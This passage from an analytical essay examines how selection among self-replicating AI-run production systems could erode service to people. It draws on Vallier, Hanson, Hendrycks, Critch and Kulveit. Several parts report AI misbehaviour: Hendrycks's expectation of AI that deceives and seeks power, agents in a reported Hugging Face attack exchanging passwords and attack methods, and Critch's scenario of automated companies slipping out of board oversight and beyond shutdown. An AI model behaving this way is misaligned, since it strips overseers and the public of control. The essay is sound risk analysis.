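Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the type's share of all production, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is its growth rate, and *ḡ* is the average growth rate of all systems, weighted by their shares. A type that grows more slowly than average loses share even if it is growing.

Suppose unrestrained systems grow at 0.8 a year, while restrained systems give three eighths of their output to people and so grow at 0.5. If 1% of production is unrestrained at the start, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained production must rise 99-fold for the two to be equal. The ratio grows at 0.3 a year, so this takes ln 99/0.3, or about 15 years. After another 15 years, 99% of production is unrestrained. If both types grew five times as fast, unrestrained systems would make up half of production in about three years.

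In this example, the restrained systems keep growing even as their share of production falls. By the time that share is down to half, they produce about 2,100 times as much as at the start, and the people they serve are far richer. They are in trouble only if the unrestrained systems attack them or take something they need, such as land or ore. Once such a resource runs short, their output can fall along with their share.

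Selection doesn't favour hostility in itself, because spending on weapons slows a system's growth. An armed system loses share to peaceful rivals unless its weapons bring in enough to offset the lost growth.

A system's growth rate can depend on which other systems are present. If payoffs are growth rates, expanding systems in the prisoner's dilemma always grow faster than restrained ones, and restraint disappears. In the stag hunt, restrained systems take over if they start with more than two thirds of the population and disappear if they start with less. Likewise, an owner in that game had to be more than two thirds sure of the other's restraint for restraint to be the better choice.

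### Systems that choose how many copies to make

The replicator equation doesn't require anyone to plan, but the owner of a factory network, unlike a bacterium, decides how many copies of it to make. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, the philosopher Kevin Vallier (2025) tries to combine John von Neumann's game theory, in which players make choices but don't multiply, with his theory of machines that reproduce without choosing to.

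Vallier's basic unit is the "strategic replicator", a lasting lineage that has goals, controls a budget and can create or retire copies that serve as temporary workers. Some process must also shift resources towards the lineages that perform best. Vallier mainly has AI software in mind and measures performance as the return on computing capacity, but regards the mathematics as independent of the technology.

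Lineages play what Vallier calls a game with endogenous players, meaning that the play itself determines how many players there are:

1. Each lineage chooses a mix of worker types that fits its budget and its share of some common capacity.
2. The workers interact and earn returns.
3. Lineages with higher returns get more capacity for the next round.

The theory assumes that lineages compete for limited resources and choose the mix with the highest expected value to them. It also assumes that performance depends on the current population, that better performers always grow faster, and that new types are rare.

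The central result concerns average performance, *f̄*. It changes at the rate

*df̄*/*dt* = Var(*f*) + *E*

where Var(*f*) is the variance in performance across the population and *E* is the effect that the changing population has on everyone's performance. If systems don't affect one another, *E* is zero and the average can only rise. In the 15-year example it rises from 0.503 towards 0.8. Vallier proves that the average still rises if *E* never cancels more than a fraction γ of the variance, with γ below 1. The population then settles where all surviving types perform equally well.

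The proof works, but the limit on γ excludes the prisoner's dilemma, which is the game that makes competing owners worrying. If *x* is the share of restrained systems, the average payoff in that game is 2 + *x* + *x*². It falls from 4 to 2 as expansion spreads, because each system that switches to expansion gains less than the others lose in total.

Another theorem has a related problem, because the printed version leaves out the limit on γ that it needs. According to Vallier, there is always a stable mix in which no absent type would do better and average performance is at a local maximum. The prisoner's dilemma has no such mix, because the average is highest when everyone restrains, and an expanding newcomer would then do better. Vallier reports that this part of the theory has been fully verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The computer checks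 only the statement it is given, so the formal version must differ from the printed one.

Vallier extends the theory to several levels, such as lineages, the goals they pursue and the rules that govern them. Changes at one level disturb the others, and the system is stable if these disturbances fade as they pass between levels. With two levels, they fade if the product of the effects of each level on the other is below 1. In one of Vallier's examples, the effects are 0.143 and 0.188, so the product is 0.027. The proof shows that weak feedback between levels is enough for stability, but systems with strong feedback might be stable too. It therefore doesn't support Vallier's claim that the condition is the exact boundary between stability and instability.

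When γ reaches 1, Vallier expects endless cycles. This expectation is based on an analysis of a version of rock-paper-scissors, where each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the other. Production systems might cycle like this if fast growers outgrew well-defended systems, raiders robbed the fast growers, and well-defended systems outlasted the raiders. But the prisoner's dilemma also breaks the limit on γ, and it leads directly to mutual expansion instead of cycles.

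### Why good goals may not last

Vallier uses "personality engineering" to mean trying to give AI systems good goals and relying on the systems to keep them. The theorem that this approach fails assumes that aligned systems, which behave as people want, earn less than unaligned ones when they compete, and that selection acts only on earnings. The ratio of aligned to unaligned systems then falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in earnings. This is the same calculation as in the 15-year example, so the theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that aligned systems earn less.

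Vallier lists three exceptions. Personality engineering can work if nobody competes for resources, if institutions reward aligned behaviour, or if rules limit how systems may change. These exceptions lead to the theory's main recommendation, to design a constitution for the whole population instead of relying on the character of each system.

A further theorem, on the impossibility of alignment, supports the recommendation less than its name suggests. It applies to systems that can get from any state to any other by modifying themselves. Such a system can therefore reach an unstable state, but the theorem doesn't show that it will or how long that would take. A population can also be stable without serving people. The one in the 15-year example is made up entirely of unrestrained systems, and it satisfies Vallier's stability conditions perfectly.

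The theory's numbers for human control are also illustrations. In one example, human control of AI lasts about 450,000 times as long as AI control would, because the example assumes a barrier of 2.5 to losing human control and 1.2 to regaining it. Swapping the two numbers would make AI control last longer than human control.

### The race at an open frontier

Selection for speed may be strongest where nobody owns the resources yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonists who spread from star to star. A seed lands at a star and builds up a colony, which eventually launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over places that seeds reach at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first to land keeps the star.

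Suppose a colony has resources *R* when it launches. Its launch site costs *F*, each seed costs *C*, and one seed in *A* survives the journey. The expected number of new colonies, if none of the stars is taken, is

*G* = (*R* − *F*)/(*C* × *A*)

A colony that stays longer can build up *R* and have more successors, but it loses time. At the leading edge, selection favours the colonists that advance fastest, provided that *G* is at least 1. If colonies at the front had more than one successor each, some could pull ahead by leaving a little earlier and having fewer successors. Colonies at the front therefore leave earlier and earlier until each has one successor on average.

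In a hypothetical example, patient colonists grow for 100 years and then launch 1,000 seeds towards stars ten light years away. Hasty colonists launch ten seeds after 40 years. All seeds travel at half the speed of light, and a tenth of them survive. Each patient colony therefore has 100 successors after 120 years, and each hasty colony has one after 60. After 1,200 years the hasty colonists are 200 light years from home and the patient ones only 100. The hasty colonists are far fewer, but as long as their line survives, they get first choice of the stars that the patient colonists have not yet reached.

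This kind of speed is wasteful because the resources that go into the race don't improve anyone's life. Hanson finds that rapid growth at each star goes together with huge losses between stars, so colonists also put a lot of resources into tougher seeds. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives, then one in a million survives when seeds are twice as tough, and one in a thousand when they are four times as tough. Colonists who fall behind the front mostly hurry to catch up, and may leave large amounts of resources unused behind them.

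The result depends on colonists having different or changeable values, acting independently and spreading for long enough. Hanson says that other assumptions would also be reasonable. *Space races*, a later analysis of fast settlement, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work with, whereas long-range settlement would take only a few generations. If one type leaves 10% more successors per generation than the rest and starts at 1% of the population, it makes up only 1.3% after three generations and needs about 48 to reach half. But the long-range plan in *Space races* isn't designed to be as fast as possible, so competition among the settlers could still push them towards another strategy.

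A colonist who cared about people could expand at full speed and build homes behind the frontier later. This would not slow the colonist's expansion, but the intention to build homes would have to survive many generations in which it gave no competitive advantage.

On Earth, governments can reach a new mine or solar farm within hours, so they could enforce ownership if they agreed on it. Hanson's model fits places where governments haven't agreed on ownership, which might include parts of the seabed and useful orbits. Hanson (2008) later argued that the colonists' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, coordination is only local, with genes cooperating within a body and animals within a group, while the groups compete.

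### Self-replicating probes

Astronomers argued about a similar race in the 1980s. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the galaxy. He reasoned that any advanced civilisation would build probes that copied themselves at each star, and that the copies would spread through the galaxy within about 300 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, yet nobody has seen a probe.

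Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that sensible civilisations would refuse to build such machines, since nobody could be sure of stopping them. After about 120 doublings, the descendants of a 100-ton seed like NASA's would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way, although travel times would slow their growth long before then. Sagan and Newman also thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons powerful enough to do it. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they conclude that societies that last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy are the least likely to do so aggressively.

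Sagan and Newman expect selection to remove aggressive civilisations before they leave home, while Hanson expects it to favour the fastest colonists after they leave. He argues in *The Great Filter* that others would outnumber colonists who linger or choose not to replicate. For the galaxy to stay empty, selection at home has to be almost perfect. If each of 1,000 civilisations independently had a 99% chance of never launching a probe, the chance that none launched one would be about 1 in 23,000.

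The lack of visible probes doesn't settle the argument. Other civilisations may not exist, they may all hold back, or, as Hanson's model allows, colonists may have passed by and left lone stars like ours untouched.

Another suggestion is that copying errors turned some probes into predators, which then ate the rest. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan tested this idea in 2019 with simulations of probes moving through a network of stars. They used versions of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists developed for predators and prey. In their basic form these are

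*dN*/*dt* = *rN* − *aNP*

*dP*/*dt* = *abNP* − *mP*

*N* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. Prey copy themselves at a rate *r*, and each predator catches them at a rate *a*. Each catch yields *b* new predators, and predators die at a rate *m*. Predators starve when prey become scarce, so they can't easily wipe out the prey. In Forgan's simulations both populations usually settled at steady levels, often with more prey than predators, though some went through repeated booms and busts. Predation usually left plenty of probes, so it didn't explain their absence.

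In the basic predator-prey equations, the populations balance at *N* = *m*/(*ab*) prey and *P* = *r*/*a* predators, so if the prey copy themselves twice as fast, there are twice as many predators and no more prey. If factories followed the same equations, faster production would mostly benefit raiders. But real owners could spend some of their extra output on defence, which the equations don't allow for.

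### Does selection favour selfish AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the selection argument to AI in general. AI systems vary, developers copy and adapt the successful ones, and companies and armed forces drop those that do worse. Hendrycks expects the survivors to be systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, so AI systems might cooperate well with one another and still neglect people.

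*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls AI behavior selfish when it expands AI's influence at people's expense, even without bad intentions. A system that automates a task and puts many people out of work counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. By this definition, a factory that sells only to other factories because they pay more would also be selfish.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* that AI development is more like breeding animals than evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient and harmless ones, as breeders chose docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it reproduced and competed without human supervision. A factory network that builds more of itself without anyone approving each new factory comes close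 to that case.

A second difficulty for Hendrycks's argument is that he doesn't say how large the selfish systems' advantage would be. If their growth rate were only 0.01 a year higher than the others', they would need about 460 years, instead of 15, to go from 1% to half of the population.

The unrestrained systems' advantage could even disappear. The restrained systems in the 15-year example always give people three eighths of their output. If they instead kept giving the same amount as at the start, like the democracy that held its consumption steady, the unrestrained systems would never get beyond 1.6% of all production. People would be as well off as at the start but get none of the growth, so the restrained systems would have to share more at some point, and their share of production would then begin to fall.

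### What can block harmful selection

Selection requires differences that systems pass on to their copies. If all systems start out identical and copy themselves exactly, selection cannot occur. But exact copying alone does not prevent selection, because rival owners will probably start with different designs, and their copies would keep those differences.

Even rare copying errors matter eventually. Suppose a large population starts out entirely restrained, but one new copy in a million is unrestrained and passes this on. If restrained systems grow at a rate of 0.5 per year and unrestrained ones at 0.8, unrestrained systems make up half the population after about 44 years. With one error in a billion copies, it takes 67 years, so making the copying a thousand times more accurate delays this point by 23 years.

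Systems can also change by learning from one another. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) cites reports of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents used a message board to exchange passwords and methods of attack. Later agents also accepted an earlier one's mistaken idea of how their task would be scored. None of the agents is known to have made a full copy of itself, but ideas and aims still spread among them. Factories that copy themselves exactly could change in the same way if their control systems could exchange instructions.

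A single owner can select against harmful variants, as a breeder would. To stop unrestrained systems from gaining share in the 15-year example, the owner would have to shut down about 26% of them each year. If everything grew ten times as fast, the owner would have to shut down 95% a year, and so would need to find them quickly. But owners still compete with each other, and one who removes the fastest systems may lose share to one who doesn't.

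Letting the systems vote on common rules would not remove the need for an owner. Vallier argues that no fair voting rule can withstand voters who copy themselves. A faction that loses a majority vote by 60 to 40 could win the next one by making 21 copies of its members.

Cooperation can spread by itself if the benefits go mainly to other cooperators. Suppose helping costs a system *c* and brings its partner *b*, and let *r* measure how much likelier a cooperator is than a non-cooperator to have a cooperating partner. Cooperation spreads if

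*rb* > *c*

Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. Vallier's proof of it mistakenly gives cooperators and non-cooperators the same expected help, so the only difference between them would be the cost of cooperating. In the standard proof, cooperators receive more help because they meet one another more often. In Vallier's example, sharing resources costs 0.15 and brings a benefit of 0.40, so *r* has to be above 0.375 for systems to cooperate. AI systems built from the same code, with an *r* of 0.5, would cooperate, but unrelated ones, with an *r* of 0.1, wouldn't. Factories that build their copies next door would also tend to have similar neighbours. But this cooperation only helps people if they are among those who benefit, and closely related factories might cooperate against everybody else.

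Other systems can also punish those that stop serving people, for example by refusing to trade with them. Chassang studies this with an imaginary farming economy. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm can make beer only by trading with a farm of the other kind. Each farm gives some of its beer to people and uses the rest to expand. Farms can see one another's rules before they trade.

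Farms that share with people but trade with anyone lose out to selfish farms. It helps if farms refuse to trade with those that don't share, but this enforcement can fade away because a farm that shares and trades with everyone does just as well as the enforcers. Selfish farms can then return. Chassang's remedy is a rule against trading with any farm that doesn't have the same rule. If the enforcers give half their beer to people, they grow faster than selfish farms when fewer than a third of farms are selfish, but lose to them when more than a third are.

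If selfish farms keep appearing by chance, the population eventually spends almost all its time in the selfish state, because it enters that state more easily than it leaves. This can take a very long time, however. By Chassang's formula, a single selfish farm among 99 enforcers has about one chance in 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> of taking over. When mutations are frequent, many selfish farms can appear together, which makes a takeover much more likely.

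Chassang also proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and refuse trade only when they are a large majority, and otherwise behave like selfish farms. In a model with only these two types and very rare mutations, every farm is a pragmatic enforcer at least half the time. But people get nothing when the pragmatic enforcers are without that large majority.

In a simulation, an OpenAI model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm followed a short written constitution, which the model revised after every round. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each set of starting rules, with these average results:

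| Starting rules | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse farms that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse farms without such a trading rule | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The strict enforcers gave people a larger share than farms with the simpler trading rule, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. The pragmatic farms did best. Sharing still declined under all four sets of rules, and without the pragmatic version it fell to about 6% in the last 20 rounds. The test was severe, because in every round each farm had a one-in-four chance that the model would rewrite one of its rules from scratch, and 40 of the 100 farms were replaced.

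Refusing to trade works only if systems need one another and can see one another's rules. Chassang accepts that it would fail if production became highly concentrated. It would also fail against a production system with full closure, because such a system makes everything it needs and doesn't have to trade.

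## How competing automated companies could stop serving people

Companies that trade with each other can reach full closure as a group even if none has it alone. If a mine, a steelworks, a chip maker and a robot factory can meet all of one another's needs, outsiders achieve little by refusing to trade with them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how such a group might form and then gradually stop serving people. In his main story, this happens without anyone starting a war or any company setting out to harm anyone.

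### The production web

The story begins with ordinary office software:

1. Several technology firms sell programs that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, and some companies use it to replace the chief executive. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind.
2. The most automated companies make deals faster than people can, so they trade more and more with each other. Suppliers of materials, buildings and power join manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, and soon the group needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs.
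3. People get plenty of cheap goods. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. Courts don't help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
4. People eventually agree that the companies threaten their survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply most of what people need, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to keep anyone content, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

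Critch calls the group of companies a "production web" and retells its story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. The companies then move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries must relax theirs or fall behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same outcome whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there because anyone who wanders off hurries back. In the production web, competition corrects deviations in the same way. If one company brings back its human managers, it loses business to the others, and if a government closes a company, a competitor takes over its customers.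 Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer.

In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations build self-replicating "factory-factories", each of which takes six hours to assemble and builds five more every day. Their number would double about every nine hours, far faster than any of the engineering estimates for ordinary machinery, though he takes no position on the real speed. Three of the organisations agree to divide the Earth to avoid a conflict, and each then fills its sector with factories. People can therefore lose everything even when the owners of production are at peace and keep their agreements.

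All the versions end badly partly because Critch assumes that companies always adopt the most efficient method. One reader pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against them. Either could slow the process, perhaps enough for governments to catch up.

### Whether obedient AI would prevent it

In the discussion below the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain why the companies' owners lose out. He argued that a company that faithfully served its shareholders would also replace its workers, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its output, but the shareholders would still own the proceeds and could ask for them. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI running the company would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. Long before that, it would warn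 the board and look for a deal with other companies. Christiano concluded that the AI in the story must be misaligned with its owners.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the AI checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip more and more of them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes all the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

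Small losses could then compound. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, 10,000 decisions in a row would preserve only 37%. This happens only if each error builds on the last and nobody corrects it. A board that checked the results once a year and could still reverse them would lose much less.

Christiano also argued that competition would squeeze out human needs very slowly. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99% of output and one group reinvests 95%, the group's share of the world economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share falls by only 31%, which strengthens his point. But his argument holds only for people who consume a small part of their output, since a group that reinvested 60% would end up with about 3% of its original share.

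Critch agreed that looking after people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency builds fully automated companies, which give that culture a lead. The other culture copies the faction's methods to keep up and develops a similar faction of its own. The two factions then cooperate to take over.

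Christiano asked why the companies would cooperate, since an American company that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. Mutual gain would give the companies a reason to trade, but not a reason to favour each other over their owners.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. The United States, its main allies and China produced over two fifths of world output at the time, and their governments already regulated companies to prevent much smaller harms. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger in time, and they were few enough to negotiate. Critch's personal judgement was still that the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century was 10% or more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit,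 Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much higher personal estimate that he gave in 2024, a 50% chance that people gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result.

Christiano's objection works best for harms that fall on a company's own shareholders. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent harms that fall mostly on others. Suppose a thousand equal owners share one water supply. A new factory earns its owner $1 million a year and does $10 million of damage, but only $10,000 of it falls on that owner. An AI that served the owner perfectly would recommend building the factory. If all thousand owners build one, each gains $1 million and loses $10 million. A good adviser would also recommend a rule against such factories, so the outcome depends on whether the owners can agree on that rule and enforce it, which is the problem Critch had in mind.

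People who own no shares are in a worse position, because an AI that obeys its owners has no duty to them at all.

### Whether the factories need customers

Such people might still matter as customers. An informal forecast published online in 2025 describes an "Autofac Era", named after Philip K. Dick's story, in which consumer demand still drives an almost fully automated economy. In this scenario, AI learns to do nearly all mental work within three years and nearly all physical work a year or two later, and output then doubles every one to three years. The AI has no wants of its own, so nothing gets made unless people want it.

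Few people have jobs in this economy. Governments invest in the automated companies and use the returns to pay everyone a regular income. The forecaster argues that governments have to do this, because without many consumers the economy would collapse and there would be no money to pay for AI. Even people with no other income would live in luxury by today's standards, though they might feel poor compared with trillionaires.

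This scenario requires that researchers fail to give AI its own motivation within five years, which the forecaster thinks is 70% likely. Even then, the forecaster sees a 35% chance that an AI disaster spoils it, not counting AI that kills everyone. Together, these guesses put the chance of the comfortable version at a little under 50%. The forecaster also expects it to last only five to ten years before AI gains its own motivation.

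Readers objected that an economy doesn't need large numbers of consumers. One pointed out that if the rich keep the money, they will spend it on palaces, aircraft, rockets and the like, or invest it. Another argued that the pursuit of power could keep growth going by itself, since owners in an arms race always want more.

The economics mostly supports the objectors. Somebody has to want the output, but that output can be new factories or weapons as well as consumer goods. In von Neumann's calculation, an economy grows fastest when consumers take nothing. A company also doesn't gain by giving its customers the money to buy its products. If it pays $100 in tax and the people who receive the money spend it on the company's products, the company gets its $100 back but has given the products away.

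A shortage of customers could still cause trouble during the changeover. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of the income. If wages disappeared quickly, shops and their suppliers would lose sales before anyone could convert them to making machinery, and the resulting slump might discourage investment. This is a reason to support incomes for a few years, but not indefinitely.

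The forecaster replied that a handful of owners would soon have all the comforts they wanted, after which growth would stall or turn into a bubble. The forecaster also suggested that owners might compete for followers, and that billions of people without incomes could attack the factories. The threat of attack is the strongest reply, but it replaces the original argument that owners need people's spending. People would get an income because they were dangerous, and automated weapons could make them less dangerous.

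Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model a related question, whether automation can continue without workers' savings to finance it. They call AI and robots that do people's work "artificial labour". Automation reaches "breakaway" when

σ<sub>*K*</sub>*Y*<sub>*K*</sub> + σ<sub>Λ</sub>*Y*<sub>Λ</sub> ≥ *T*

Here *Y*<sub>*K*</sub> is the income from ordinary capital, *Y*<sub>Λ</sub> is the income from artificial labour, and each σ is the share of the corresponding income that its owners save. *T* is the investment needed to maintain the machines and automate further tasks.

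In the following hypothetical example, owners save 30% of their income and *T* is 22.

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income from capital | 40 | 38 |
| Income from artificial labour | 20 | 40 |
| Income from human labour | 40 | 17 |
| Total output | 100 | 95 |
| Owners' savings | 18 | 23.4 |

Before the change, owners' savings fall 4 short of what automation needs, so workers' savings have to make up the difference. Afterwards, owners can pay for everything themselves, even though total output has fallen. Automation can therefore become self-financing while making the economy poorer, because it moves income from workers to owners. The model assumes that savings turn into investment, so it doesn't test whether a lack of customers would discourage investors.

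Some people might keep their wages for a long time. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If every job has five such tasks and machines can do 90% of all tasks, 41% of jobs still need a person. If machines can do 99%, only 5% of jobs still need one. The people who still have jobs may earn more, even as total wages fall.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) has a gloomier model, in which people's share of all labour income shrinks towards zero as AI does more of the work. But it assumes that human wages fall exponentially. Edhan and Hellman find that adding artificial labour can raise total wages if it is a poor enough substitute for people. Self-replicating factories would need machines that are good substitutes, so the gloomier result is more likely for them.

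### States that no longer need their citizens

People who lose their value as workers and customers might still look to the government for protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, like companies, serve people partly because they need them. As AI takes over people's roles in the economy, culture and the state, people could lose influence without any AI trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss "gradual disempowerment".

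Taxes are one of these ties. Suppose a government spends 20 on schools, which later raise its tax revenue by 30. If machines take over nine tenths of the work and the same schools raise revenue by only 3, a government that cared only about money would close them. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated citizens and invested in them, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

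Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler who treats their families badly risks a coup. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. Machines could do all these jobs without refusing orders, and could also help a government predict protests and stop them early.

Binder compares this future with today's petrostates, whose rulers get their income from oil and can ignore their people. He warns that full automation could make every state a petrostate. Citizens who neither pay taxes nor serve as soldiers would lose the influence they gained when rulers depended on them.

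Oil states suggest that people in this position can lose their political influence without becoming poor. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on public jobs and services while allowing little political opposition. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that it matters whether democracy or oil comes first. But Norway also taxes its people heavily, so its government still depends on them.

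Another danger is that a state can treat its citizens generously and still leave out most of the people who live there. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, most residents are foreigners without citizenship. On Forethought's podcast, the economist Sam Hammond discussed the country as a preview of how a government might work when goods are plentiful. When the interviewer remarked that conditions must be quite different for guest workers, Hammond answered only that they were better than in some neighbouring countries.

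Comparing a fully automated state to an oil state may understate the danger to political freedom, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and guard their palaces, and a fully automated state might not. The comparison is weaker evidence that people would go hungry, because buying a population's loyalty becomes cheaper as output grows.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people are rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to get what they need because automated companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, suppose a household spends 2% of its income on the land that grows its food. If the economy and the price of land both grow 32-fold while the household's income only doubles, the same land costs 32% of its income. Cheap manufactured goods wouldn't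 make up for this if the household couldn't afford to eat.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, although people have often organised to change how a technology develops. Expectations alone can also change events. For example, a bank can fail because its customers fear that it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that the greatest upheaval might come before advanced AI, as people react to the prospect of it.

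Kulveit and colleagues consider opposition, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and early conflict could lead to a harsher government as easily as to a fairer one. The outcome depends heavily on when resistance starts, because a general strike can stop production while people still do half of the work, but not once they do none of it.

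Nobody has tested the whole argument. Chassang's simulation of farms, in which people's share of the beer kept shrinking, comes closest, but it included no human owners, government or voters who could object.

### What would keep production serving people

Spreading ownership would give more people the protection that Christiano expects shareholders to have. A public fund could hold shares in automated companies for everyone, much as governments do in the Autofac Era. People would need some safeguard against selling their shares too early. If capital doubles every year, a person who sells $1,000 of shares gives up shares that would be worth $32,000 five years later.

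Owning today's companies might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A fund that automatically received shares in every new company would avoid part of that problem, but it would still depend on courts to enforce its claims against companies much richer than the government.

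Law also has to deal with damage that no owner has a reason to prevent. In the water example, charging each factory for the full $10 million of damage would make the factory unprofitable. But inspectors would have to measure the damage, and in Critch's story they lose track of the companies long before the water runs out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major company decisions they make. They also propose limits on what AI may own and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. However, companies gain more from evading rules that cost them more profit.

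A tax could support people without slowing growth much. If a company reinvested everything and grew at 0.8 a year, a tax of 5% of output would reduce its growth to 0.76, and the company would take 17 years to fall to half the size of an untaxed competitor. After output had doubled four times, which would take less than four years, the tax would pay for everything people consume today.

*Position* recommends that governments pass a "token tax", named after the small units of text that AI models process, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. But a government that provides most people's income also gains power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people escape dependence on companies by depending on the state. A payment fixed in the constitution would give officials less power than one they could withhold from their opponents.

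People would therefore need a way to control the government that doesn't depend on their economic value. Voting can provide this because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a factory owner's. The law would have to reserve votes for people, since software could otherwise outvote them by copying itself. Elections could also gradually lose influence if politicians relied on AI to explain existing laws and write new ones.

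To prevent this, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individual citizens. They doubt that direct democracy would be enough, because AI could also influence what voters want. They write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A vote also matters only if the people or machines with the weapons obey the result. Citizens have the best chance of securing that obedience while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers.

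## Replication limits and cooperation built into the machines

Laws and votes protect people only while somebody can enforce them. Engineers have therefore proposed building limits into the machines, so that a factory can't copy itself without something supplied from outside. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. They want national and international law to ban replicators that fail this test. Such limits can work well against accidents and theft, but they are much weaker against the owner, who usually knows how to remove them and may be racing competitors.

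### Instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries a complete description of itself, as do living cells and NASA's lunar factory. Freitas and Merkle point out that this isn't logically necessary. In a "broadcast architecture", a central computer keeps the plans and sends out instructions. The machines that do the building store no plans, so copying stops if the broadcast stops. By 1992 Merkle had reduced these machines to what he called "gutless wonders", which could follow little more than an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left.

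Cells use a similar arrangement. The nucleus sends out messenger molecules, which the cell's protein-making machinery uses as instructions. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which blocking one kind of message cut production of the matching protein by 98%. The method could also work for large machines. An article from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggests that people could keep the plans for self-replicating space factories on Earth and transmit them as needed.

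One weakness is that somebody could record the broadcast. A machine that can store the complete instructions needs to receive them only once. Freitas and Merkle think less abstract instructions are generally safer. An order to build another motor is useful to anyone with a similar machine, while a list of arm movements works only if every part is in exactly the same place.

Detailed instructions suit an assembly line better than a mine. A million identical arms can follow one broadcast, but every rock face is different, so a million mining robots would each need separate instructions or enough local intelligence to work from general orders. Adding local intelligence makes the site less dependent on the broadcast.

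Central control also gives a rival an obvious target. Freitas and Merkle prefer a single source of control for safety, but they note that local control is more robust. An owner who expected a war would want spare transmitters and copies of the plans at many sites, which would undo much of the protection that central control provides.

### Vitamin parts as a safeguard

Designers can withhold parts from a self-replicating machine as well as instructions. An engineer can make a factory depend on "vitamin parts", which it can't make itself, or on a fuel that doesn't occur in nature. A machine that escaped by accident would then lack what it needs to build copies. Freitas and Merkle describe a design with both safeguards. Tiny robot arms on two surfaces assemble more arms, doubling their number at each step, but all their parts, power and instructions come from outside.

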